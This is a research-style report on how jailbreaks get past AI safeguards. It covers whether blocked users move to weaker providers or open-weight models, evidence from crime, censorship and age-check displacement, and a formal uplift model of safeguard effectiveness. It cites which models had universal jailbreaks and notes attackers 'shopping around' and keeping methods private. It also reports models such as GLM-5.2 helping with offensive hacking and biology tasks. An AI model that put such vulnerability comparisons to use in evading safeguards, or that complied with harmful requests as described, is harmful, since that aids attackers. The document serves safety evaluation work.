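Later defences seem to handle known methods better. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that of the jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN, 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject, but that would give it more reason to exaggerate the number of working jailbreaks than to understate it.

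*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. The two models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most successful attacks came from methods that adjust each attempt in response to the last. A fixed method is easy to post online, but carrying out an adaptive one takes software or a patient person. If this pattern holds, people who only copy text will fall further behind those with skill or good tools.

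How quickly a provider reacts can matter more than how many people know the method. Suppose 50 new people a day start using a published jailbreak. If it works for 240 days, like the oldest of the five that Shen and colleagues studied, 12,000 people will have used it. If the provider blocks it after three weeks, roughly what Anthropic needed to block the Amazon technique in Fable 5, about 1,050 people will have used it. With the daily retraining that Clymer and colleagues propose, only 50 will have. But those 50 may include the person the safeguard exists to stop, and one day may be enough for that person to get what they want.

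A quick fix can also be hard to check. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI reported a jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

Some jailbreakers keep their methods private because they know that developers patch methods that become public. In one Discord group, members asked each other not to post their jailbreaks on public platforms, and one family of prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A private method helps fewer people, possibly including the most committed, but may work for longer. Bounty programmes offer to pay people who disclose such methods. The top prize in Anthropic's 2025 challenge was $20,000, which could tempt a hobbyist, but a criminal who earns more than that from a working method has little reason to disclose it.

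## Does blocking verbal bypasses push capable users to technical ones?

People whose verbal bypasses are blocked probably don't all move on to technical ones. Evidence from crime prevention, censorship and age checks suggests that some give up and many of the others take the easiest alternative. For an AI user in 2026, that could be another chatbot with weaker safeguards. Altering a model or running one privately is likely to appeal mainly to people who already know how, and they are hard to count.

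The strong form of the displacement claim is that blocking achieves nothing, because everyone a safeguard stops gets the same help by another route. If that were true, companies would be wasting the money they spend defending hosted models while anyone can download an open-weight one. The weak form is that some people switch to another route, while others quit or settle for less useful help. A safeguard can then still be worth having, depending on how many people switch and how much they lose by switching.

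A blocked person has several options:

| What the person does next | What it takes | What the first provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a new verbal bypass | More attempts, or a fresh method to copy | More suspicious requests |
| Tries a technical bypass on the same model | Tools or engineering | Automated traffic, or an odd retraining job |
| Returns with a stolen or false account | Money, or a convincing false identity | Apparently a different customer |
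| Goes to a provider with weaker safeguards | A new account | The user stops asking |
| Runs an open-weight model, altered or not | Suitable hardware and some know-how | The user stops asking |
| Uses books, search engines or other people | Time, and often expertise | The user stops asking |
| Gives up | Nothing | The user stops asking |

The last four look identical in the provider's logs, but researchers in other fields have sometimes observed both sides of a barrier.

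### When crime moves

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that had made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, to see whether offenders committed other crimes instead. They concluded that this displacement is the exception, and that when it happens it usually cancels only part of the gain.

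The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the evaluations' results down by type of displacement. One evaluation could check for several types, and evaluators made 572 checks in total. They observed displacement in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they observed that crime also fell in places or categories the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

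| What the offender might change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed | Rough equivalent for an AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% | Using another provider |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% | Taking up a different harmful project |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% | Choosing a different victim |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% | Using a technical bypass instead of a verbal one |
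| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% | Waiting for a new bypass or a better open-weight model |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, large or small, not the share of offenders who moved. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved to nearby areas, and on average the amount prevented was larger.

Evaluators mostly checked whether crime had moved to another place, and they checked for a change of method only 49 times. The Center accepts that the research may undercount cases such as a burglar who takes up internet fraud, since he no longer appears in the local burglary figures. Similarly, someone who switches to a downloaded open-weight model no longer appears in a chatbot provider's figures.

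The Center's explanation of which offenders move is more useful for AI than the averages. When one opportunity is blocked, career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to look for another than people who offend because it is easy. After street closures and intensive policing disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade. Researchers learned that these women had been in it only because the money was easy.

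Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. In the early 1990s, New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines. Crime at the machines fell, and there was no sign that the offenders had turned to robbing banks, which takes more nerve and different skills.

Someone who only knows how to type requests into a chatbot will probably try a second chatbot before learning to retrain a model. A programmer who already runs models at home has much less to learn. The people who switch to technical bypasses when verbal ones are blocked should therefore mostly be those who already had the skills.

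Displacement is probably more common online than in the crime figures. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street and risk arrest, while a chatbot user can open a competitor's website in a few seconds. Some offenders stay away from neighbouring areas because they don't know how far a crackdown extends. A person banned by one AI company might also assume that the others are watching, but could easily check by trying the same request on another company's chatbot.

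### Evading censorship in China

Censorship is closer to AI safeguards, because getting around it takes a tool that people can use from home. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, most of whom received free 18-month access to a tool for reaching blocked websites. (*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published version by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives the number of students as roughly 1,400.)

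Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of those who did spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks. SCCEI puts the share of students who used it for foreign news at under 5%, unless the researchers had given them an extra incentive. If cost were the main thing keeping people behind the firewall, removing that cost should have had a much larger effect.

For four months, some students received newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash prizes. After the prizes stopped, these students still spent an average of 435% more time on foreign news sites, and about 23% of those newly exposed to such news later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them.

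Some blocked AI users may be in the same position. People who have never used an unrestricted model may think finding one isn't worth the trouble, but a good experience could make them regular users.

But the students had not been looking for the blocked news, whereas a person refused by an AI has just asked it for something. People who lose a service they already use may be a better comparison. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, and Chen and Yang cite research showing that the block increased demand for evasion tools. Just over half of the people who had been posting from mainland China kept posting, which required a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. One VPN rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among China's most downloaded iPhone apps.

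How much people want blocked content seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is to reach. The Beijing students mostly ignored a free tool because they had little desire for what it unlocked. Instagram's users had to find a tool themselves, and about half did.

Many Instagram users who got VPNs to keep sharing photos also used them to visit sites that China had blocked for years, such as Twitter. Unrestricted AI models could spread in the same way. A novelist who downloads one to write a gory scene also has a model that will answer questions about weapons. Few novelists will ask it any, but a provider that refuses popular, harmless material may teach many people to use the technical route.

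### Age checks on pornography

The best measurement of where blocked people go comes from American laws on pornography. Twenty-five states have required adult websites to verify users' ages since 2023. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked access in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. It compares people in states where Pornhub had closed with people in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the closure to eight weeks after. Software on each device recorded the sites it visited, so the data include visits by users who pretended to be in another state.

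| What happened to time on the 25 most-used adult sites | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that obeyed the law |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | About 50% | Not applicable |
| It continued on sites that obeyed the law, apparently through VPNs | About 30% | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | About 10% | 21% |
| It stopped | About 10% | 21% |

About a fifth of the affected time disappeared, so the strong form of the displacement claim fails here too. But the other four fifths continued in some form, which is discouraging for anyone who expects most misuse of AI to stop when one provider improves its safeguards.

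Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. Some of that time may have been spent viewing Pornhub's notice that it had closed, or legally passing another site's age check, though they think both were minor.

They also measured hours, which can give a very different result from a count of people, because most of the time spent on adult sites could continue even if most users stopped. Among devices that visited these sites at all, the heaviest-using third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes, or about eight seconds. If everyone in the lightest third had quit, total time would have fallen by less than half a percent.

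A small group could similarly account for most of the harm done with AI. If so, a provider that judged its safeguard by the number of people stopped would overestimate how much harm it had prevented, because a few committed users would do more harm than the many casual ones.

Users aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. This fits the idea that people switch more easily when they know the alternatives, although age is only a rough guide to technical skill. The panel included no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and did not capture anything watched in a private browsing window.

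Other studies of age checks relied on search data, which can exaggerate both the drop in visits to sites that comply and the shift to ways around the checks. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that obeyed them had fallen by 51%. Searches for a large site that ignored them had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

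Each percentage is relative to a different starting number, and a person may search for several sites before settling on one, so the percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. Brown and colleagues also point out that Google locates a search by the user's internet address. People who turn on a VPN therefore seem to leave the state, which makes the local fall look bigger than it is.

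The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, found in 2025 that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. That could mean interest faded, or that most people who wanted a VPN had one by then.

Britain introduced age checks in July 2025. According to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, Pornhub said that its visits from the UK then fell by 77%. If Pornhub counted visitors by their apparent location, someone in Leeds with a VPN set to the Netherlands would have counted as Dutch. The 77% would then include people who had quit, people who had gone to other sites and people who were still visiting through a VPN. Similarly, a large fall in the jailbreaks an AI company detects could include users who stopped, users who moved to other services and users whose jailbreaks the company no longer detects.

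A VPN is a technical tool, but installing one takes a few minutes and no understanding of how it works. The evidence from pornography therefore suggests that ordinary people will use a technical bypass once someone has packaged it as an app, but not that they would build one themselves.

Pornography sites also have unusually good substitutes. A person blocked from Pornhub lost very little by switching to XVideos and nothing by using a VPN. A blocked AI user may have to accept a less capable model, which should make switching less attractive.

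### Another provider

In July 2026, users blocked by the best-defended chatbots could easily find a less well-defended one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's tests on four leading models. The tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Software picked 1,000 combinations of known jailbreak techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

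A combination counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's standard in at least one of these subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

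Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal. Someone who had tried them on Claude without success could have pasted them into Grok and got answers without any more technical skill. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points in these models that the random search had found, so an attacker would not have needed unusual insight to find them.

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way, but they tested models and did not study how terrorists behave. Their prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, the $58 figure is useful mainly for comparing that model with the others. They did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have given an attacker much uplift. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which might have got through the two stronger models' defences.

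The easiest provider to attack can depend on the subject. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other subject Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. People seeking help with hacking might therefore end up using a different provider from people seeking help with bioterrorism.

This kind of displacement depends on differences between providers' safeguards, so a common standard could reduce it. But blocked users would then have more reason to consider models that no provider controls.

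### How good are open-weight models?

A blocked person loses less by switching to an open-weight model if it is nearly as capable as the hosted one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the difference in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index of general ability.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

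These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can deliberately or accidentally prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests are probably the fairer measure.

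In cybersecurity, the lag is somewhat longer than Raschka's general figure for the best open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

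With a six-month lag, a hacker who switches to an open-weight model gets about what the best hosted model could do half a year earlier. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within five months anyone could download a model with a higher general score, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4. A safeguard on a hosted model therefore gives defenders months to find and fix the flaws that a strong model would reveal, but if they do nothing, it only postpones the attacks.

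A model can also be dangerous even if it is well behind the strongest hosted models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only that much ability loses nothing by using GLM-5.3 instead of a stronger hosted model. For a particular crime, the general lag therefore matters less than whether the best model available without a safeguard is good enough.

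Some open-weight models will help with risky tasks even if no one has removed their refusal training. GLM-5.2, an earlier version, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The remaining obstacle is running the model. The most capable open-weight models are too large for an ordinary laptop, so the user has to rent powerful computers, settle for a smaller model or find a company that hosts the large one. Renting takes money and some skill. Using a hosted model may take no more skill than using ChatGPT, but the hosting company can screen requests and close accounts.

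### Who uses models without safeguards?

Measurements of what these models can do don't show who uses them. The clearest example of people using them is criminals who make sexual images of children, typically with modified image models. Safeguards did not necessarily drive these criminals to modified models, since many may never have tried a hosted service.

Hackers have chosen different methods. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 could surely have run an open-weight model, but it lied to Claude instead. Capable people seem to have little reason to give up a stronger model while an easy verbal bypass still works on it. This is weak support for displacement, because it suggests that they choose methods based on effort and could switch if the easy one stopped working.

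Other users disguise themselves rather than leave a hosted model. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed over possible weapons work had already got around its ban on users from certain regions. They evidently thought the hosted model was worth the trouble of obtaining false access, even though they could have downloaded a weaker one.

Download counts would not settle the matter, because a fraudster's download looks the same as one by a writer of erotic fiction or a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a single copy can serve thousands of people and many downloaded models are probably never run.

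Brown and colleagues could measure displacement because they followed the same devices from one website to another. The main evidence on how AI users respond to refusals comes from Grosse and Ebert's survey and Kireyev's chat logs, neither of which tracked people across providers. A browsing panel could record blocked users' visits to competing chatbots and to sites that distribute model weights, but not what they then did with a model on their own computer.

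### An example with three kinds of user

An invented example shows how a safeguard can displace very few people and still leave much of the harm in place. Suppose 1,000 people use a verbal bypass that takes each of them one hour of effort. The provider improves its safeguards, and the bypass now takes ten hours. Each person values the help at some number of hours of effort and chooses whatever leaves them best off.

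Casual users value the help at 2 hours and committed users at 15. A technical bypass would take either group 20 hours, which is more than they think the help is worth. Skilled users also value the help at 15 hours, but they can get a weaker model running in 3 hours, and they value its help at 12.

| | Casual | Committed | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Net benefit of the verbal bypass at 1 hour | 1 | 14 | 14 |
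| Net benefit of the verbal bypass at 10 hours | −8 | 5 | 5 |
| Net benefit of the technical route | −18 at best | −5 at best | 9 |
| Choice after the change | Quit | Pay the 10 hours | Switch |

Before the change, everyone uses the verbal bypass, including the skilled users, who gain 14 from it and only 9 from the technical route. Afterwards, 900 people quit, 90 put in the extra effort and 10 switch to the technical route, so the safeguard has displaced 1% of the users.

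That 1% may matter a great deal. If each skilled user does as much harm as 20 committed ones, and casual users do none, the skilled users caused about 69% of the harm before the safeguard (200 units out of 290). The safeguard has stopped nine people in ten, all of them casual users who did no harm. The only reduction in harm comes from the weaker model, which cuts the skilled users' harm by a fifth, from 200 units to 160, if harm falls in proportion to the value of the help.

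The skilled users switch when the verbal bypass costs more than the technical route plus whatever they lose by using the weaker model:

verbal cost > technical cost + (value of stronger model − value of weaker model).

With these numbers, the skilled users switch to technical bypasses when a verbal one takes more than 3 + (15 − 12) = 6 hours. Raising the time to 5 hours would therefore make all the casual users quit without displacing anyone. Above 6 hours, all ten skilled users have already switched, so strengthening the safeguard further displaces nobody else. At 16 hours the committed users quit too, because the help is worth only 15 hours to them. Displacing skilled users is therefore no reason to stop at 10 hours.

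Better open-weight models make people switch sooner. If the weaker model improves until its help is worth 14 hours, skilled users switch once the verbal bypass takes more than 4 hours. If its help is worth only 7 hours, they stay with the verbal bypass even when it takes 10, because switching would give them a net benefit of 4 hours instead of 5.

Now suppose a second company offers a model that is also worth 12 hours to the committed and skilled users, but a verbal bypass on it takes only 2. Both groups would gain 10 hours by switching, more than the 5 they get by staying or the 9 the skilled users get from the technical route. All 100 would switch, and nobody would use a technical bypass. If the second company then made its verbal bypass take 10 hours, the 90 committed users would return to the first provider and the 10 skilled users would turn to the technical route.

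## How can a safeguard's effect on a mixed population be estimated?

A company can estimate what its safeguards achieve by measuring how much time they add to an attack, then working out how many attackers would give up before they succeed. Clymer and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model they call an uplift model.

It builds on the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. Under these principles, a company first states what its safeguards must prevent and which kinds of attacker they must stop. It then lists the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous people off the system altogether, and others, such as patching, keep the rest working. Next, the company gathers evidence that the safeguards work, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it, and plans to repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appear. Finally, it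 decides whether all this is good enough and ideally publishes its reasons.

The principles do not settle how strong a safeguard has to be. If testers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, a company still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the uplift model as one way to use such a number in deciding whether to release a product.

### From test results to lost time

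Clymer and colleagues model novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The company first collects harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask along one route to large-scale harm. Members of a red team then try to get answers. The company scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. It then plots each tester's fulfilled requests against time spent. These curves may vary widely between testers, with some climbing within a day and others staying flat for weeks.

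Account bans would spoil this measurement, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. So the company leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds the time they would have needed to replace it. A separate red team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Suppose a tester spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak and would have lost three accounts, each taking 10 hours to replace. The company then records 70 hours on the curve. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods, which criminals could use but testers can't.

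The test also has to correct for the timing of patches. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, whereas a real novice has laboratory work or programming to do between questions and might benefit from only three answers a day. The company might have blocked the method by the time the novice came back with more questions. In the test, the company therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner.

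The company then combines the testers' curves into one estimate of how long it takes to get past the safeguards for any given number of requests.

### From lost time to risk

The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| t | Time a novice puts into an attempt |
| f(t) | How persistence varies, as a probability density over t |
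| p(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded model |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage each success would do, times the average chance of success:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral takes the chance of success at each length of attempt and weights it by how many people last that long. The company calculates R three times, with a different success curve each time: p_none for a world without the AI, p_pre for the AI without safeguards, and p_post for the AI with them. The uplift that remains after safeguards is

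U = R_post − R_none.

(The paper prints p_pre in its formula for R_none, but its definitions require p_none.)

Experts estimate p_none, and they estimate p_pre with help from tests of what the unguarded model can do. Nobody has to guess p_post separately, because it follows from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unguarded model. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time needed to get past them for those requests. For example, at 3 requests a day, 60 requests take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would have given after 20.

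So in this model, a safeguard reduces risk only by using up time. A novice with unlimited patience would be just as likely to succeed eventually with the safeguard as without it.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year. Half of them give up after 3 weeks, 35% after 10 weeks and 15% after 30 weeks. All the numbers are invented.

| | Persist 3 weeks | Persist 10 weeks | Persist 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
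|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 50% | 35% | 15% | |
| Chance of success, unguarded model | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1.05 |
| Chance of success, model with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 9% | 0.41 |
| Chance of success, no AI | 0% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.155 |

The figure for the model with safeguards, for instance, is 20 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.09) = 0.41. Multiplying it by D gives the expected damage.

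Without safeguards, the AI adds 1.05 − 0.155 = 0.895 successes a year. With them it adds 0.41 − 0.155 = 0.255, so the safeguards remove about 72% of the uplift. They protect completely against people who give up after 3 weeks, but they cut the success rate of the most persistent people only from 20% to 9%.

Those persistent people make 3 of the 20 attempts and account for 0.27 of the 0.41 expected successes, or about two thirds of the risk left after safeguards. The same people would have 0.12 expected successes a year without AI, and no safeguard on a chatbot can remove that part of the risk.

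The example also gives a rough estimate of the time lost to the safeguards. If the unguarded success rate rises in a straight line between the figures in the table, a 2% chance of success corresponds to 4.75 weeks of work without safeguards. Someone who persists for 10 weeks therefore loses a little over 5 weeks, and someone who persists for 30 loses nearly 15.

### How long do people persist?

The answer depends heavily on f(t), the spread of persistence, for which there is some evidence. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how long lone attackers would keep working on a biological weapon. Of those who put in at least one month, 32% would last 3 months, 16% would last 6, 8% would last a year and 4% would last two years. The share who last at least m months is therefore about 1/m. By that rule, about 14% would last 30 weeks, close to the 15%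 in the worked example.

Righetti drew on 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 14 other plots by lone attackers, and a survey of experts and forecasters. As a check, Righetti looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. These comparisons are crude, but they show a similar pattern of decline.

The recorded plots are biased in both directions as evidence of how long plotters persist. Police arrested many of the plotters, who might otherwise have continued for longer. But someone who plans an attack for a month and loses interest may never be noticed, so the records probably omit many quitters. Righetti's plausible range for the share who persist for a year is 2% to 30%.

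That range matters because most of the predicted successes come from the people who persist longest. Righetti combined the survey's estimates of persistence with its estimates of success for science graduates without specialist laboratory training. About 63% of their predicted successes came from people who would put in at least a year, and 85% from people who would put in at least six months. In the worked example, moving 10% of attempts from the 3-week group to the 30-week group raises the expected number of successes with safeguards from 0.41 to 0.59.

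Righetti uses a small example to show whom a helpful AI would help most. Of ten people attempting a project, eight would quit after one month and two would continue for three. One month of work gives a 10% chance of success and three months gives a 50% chance, so the expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5. All of the increase comes from the eight people who would have quit early. A safeguard that restores the delay undoes that increase, so it works best on impatient people.

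### When someone shares a universal jailbreak

Everything so far assumes that each novice has to spend the time E(r). If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can apply in minutes, E(r) falls almost to zero and p_post becomes p_pre. In the worked example, expected successes then rise from 0.41 to 1.05 a year, and the uplift rises from 0.255 to 0.895, a factor of about 3.5.

The increase isn't immediate, because the jailbreak saves people time but they still have to do the rest of the work. Someone who will persist for 30 weeks and is 10 weeks in when the jailbreak appears has made as much progress as they would have in 4.75 weeks with an unguarded model. Twenty more weeks with the jailbreak bring that total to 24.75 weeks, and the chance of success to about 16%, instead of 9% without the jailbreak. If the company blocks the jailbreak after four weeks, the chance is only about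 10%.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of novices who start their attempts at random times, with a jailbreak that makes the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. Across many runs, the yearly rate of damage rose after the jailbreak appeared and took three months to cross the level they had set as acceptable. Their hypothetical company promises to fix such problems, or restrict access to the model, within one month, so it would act before damage reached that level.

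The three months come from Clymer and colleagues' example numbers, and a real company could get a very different answer. If the risk was already just under the acceptable level, a jailbreak would push it over much sooner. Clymer and colleagues also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave that problem open. Some attacks on software might be that quick. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix also counts a person's progress before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk if the simulation did the same.

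The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unguarded one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this close to true for the strongest model they tested, which lost 7.7% of its score on average, but the weakest lost 33.1%.

It is harder to defend the assumption that a published jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* describes a framework in which people weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more people seek it as the cost falls. A well-publicised jailbreak lowers that cost for everyone at once. If it also doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, the expected successes would be 2.1 a year, about five times the figure with working safeguards.

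### Are the testers good enough stand-ins?

The red team's results are useful only if the testers are at least as good at getting past safeguards as the people they represent. Clymer and colleagues want the company to hire contractors for that skill, pay them bonuses for succeeding, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The testers should not own shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a product launch that the testers' success might delay. Testers can start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal could.

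A good tester probably beats a novice by a wide margin, since AISI expects a novice to take much longer than its own experts. But novices can copy jailbreaks, and a popular product will attract far more people than any red team has members. The company in the paper therefore keeps testing after release and lets its testers search the internet for new methods.

Averaging the testers' times can also hide risk. Suppose that in the worked example nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of useful work. If getting past the safeguards takes everyone 1.5 weeks, people who persist for 3 weeks have only 1.5 weeks left and never succeed. If instead a third of them know a method that takes no time and the others need 2.25 weeks, the average is still 1.5 weeks, but that third has the full 1% chance of success. This is why Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a spread of times rather than a single number.

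However, they treat that spread as unrelated to persistence. People who stick at a weapons project for 30 weeks may well be better than average at jailbreaking, if only because they get more practice. If they lost 5 weeks to the safeguards instead of nearly 15, their chance of success would be about 16%, and the total for the example would rise from 0.41 to 0.63. Reviewers of Righetti's report similarly suggested that anyone who manages the difficult laboratory work is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than average to manage the rest of a weapons project.

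The model also leaves out people who aren't novices. Righetti estimates that someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is about 20 times as likely to succeed at the laboratory work as an ordinary science graduate, and that such experts still account for a significant part of today's risk. A company could run the model separately for experts, with their own persistence and success rates, and add the results together. It would need testers who could stand in for experts, and they would be harder to find.

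### Do attempts have to be independent?

Clymer and colleagues assume, among other things, that attempts are independent, but the expected number of successes does not depend on this. If 20 people each have a 2% chance of succeeding, the expected number is 0.4 whether they work alone or all rely on the same jailbreak.

Dependence between people's attempts changes how successes are spread over time. In the worked example, an average of 0.41 successes a year could mean one every two or three years, or none for ten years and then four at once. The average damage is the same in both cases only if the damage from each success doesn't depend on the others. Hospitals and emergency services might cope much better with four attacks over a decade than with four in a month. If so, D should be higher when people share methods.

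The assumption that AI affects risk only by saving time is more doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative risk estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, each split into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and all four factors contributed, with no single factor dominating. The uplift model, however, keeps a and D the same with or without AI. If AI made each success 50% more damaging in the worked example, the uplift with safeguards would rise by 80%, from 0.255 to 0.41 × 1.5 − 0.155 = 0.46, measured in units of the damage from an unaided success.

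### Adding the option to switch

The uplift model assumes that novices respond to safeguards only by spending longer on the same requests, made in the same order. Some would instead switch to another provider or run an open-weight model, and the uplift model can be extended fairly easily to include this.

Let p_alt(t) be the chance of success with the alternative, including any time spent on its own safeguards. Let c be the time a person loses by switching, and s the share of people who know about the alternative and would use it if it were better. The success curve becomes

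p(t) = (1 − s) p_post(t) + s × max(p_post(t), p_alt(t − c)).

Suppose the alternative is a weaker model with poor safeguards. Allowing for the time lost in switching to it, the chance of success is 0.5% for people who persist for 3 weeks, 3% for those who persist for 10 weeks and 12% for those who persist for 30 weeks.

| Who switches | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.41 |
| Half | 0.515 |
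| Everybody | 0.62 |

If everybody switches to the alternative, the safeguards on the stronger model prevent 1.05 − 0.62 = 0.43 successes a year, instead of the 0.64 they would prevent if people stayed. Two thirds of the benefit remains because the alternative is worse than the unguarded model. The safeguards would prevent nothing if the alternative were equally good and took no time to reach.

Once there is an alternative, a company also has to decide what to compare its product with. There would be 0.155 successes a year with no AI and 0.62 with only the weaker model. The number is also 0.62 when the stronger model is available with safeguards and everybody switches, so in that case the stronger model adds no risk compared with having only the weaker one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses a comparison of this kind, defining uplift as the advantage that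 a strong, guarded model gives an attacker over a weak model that refuses nothing.

That comparison is fair for judging one company's contribution, but it could let every company excuse itself by blaming the others. The total risk in the example is 0.62 regardless of who is responsible. If the weaker model's provider improved its safeguards until switching was no longer worthwhile, the total would fall to 0.41. If the weaker model had good safeguards and the stronger one had none, everybody would use the stronger one and the total would be 1.05. The value of one company's safeguards therefore depends on what the other companies do.

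The differences between companies may also last. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in the previous Claude and GPT models either, but they found some in both versions of xAI's Grok that they tested. Nobody has measured s, so a company would have to try several values and see how much the estimate changed.

Attackers can also stop using AI. If getting past the safeguards takes long enough, the original formula puts their chance of success below p_none, because it assumes they keep using a chatbot even when a library would serve them better. The correction is to add p_none(t) to the options inside the maximum and use it as the minimum for people who don't switch.

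### Asking forecasters instead

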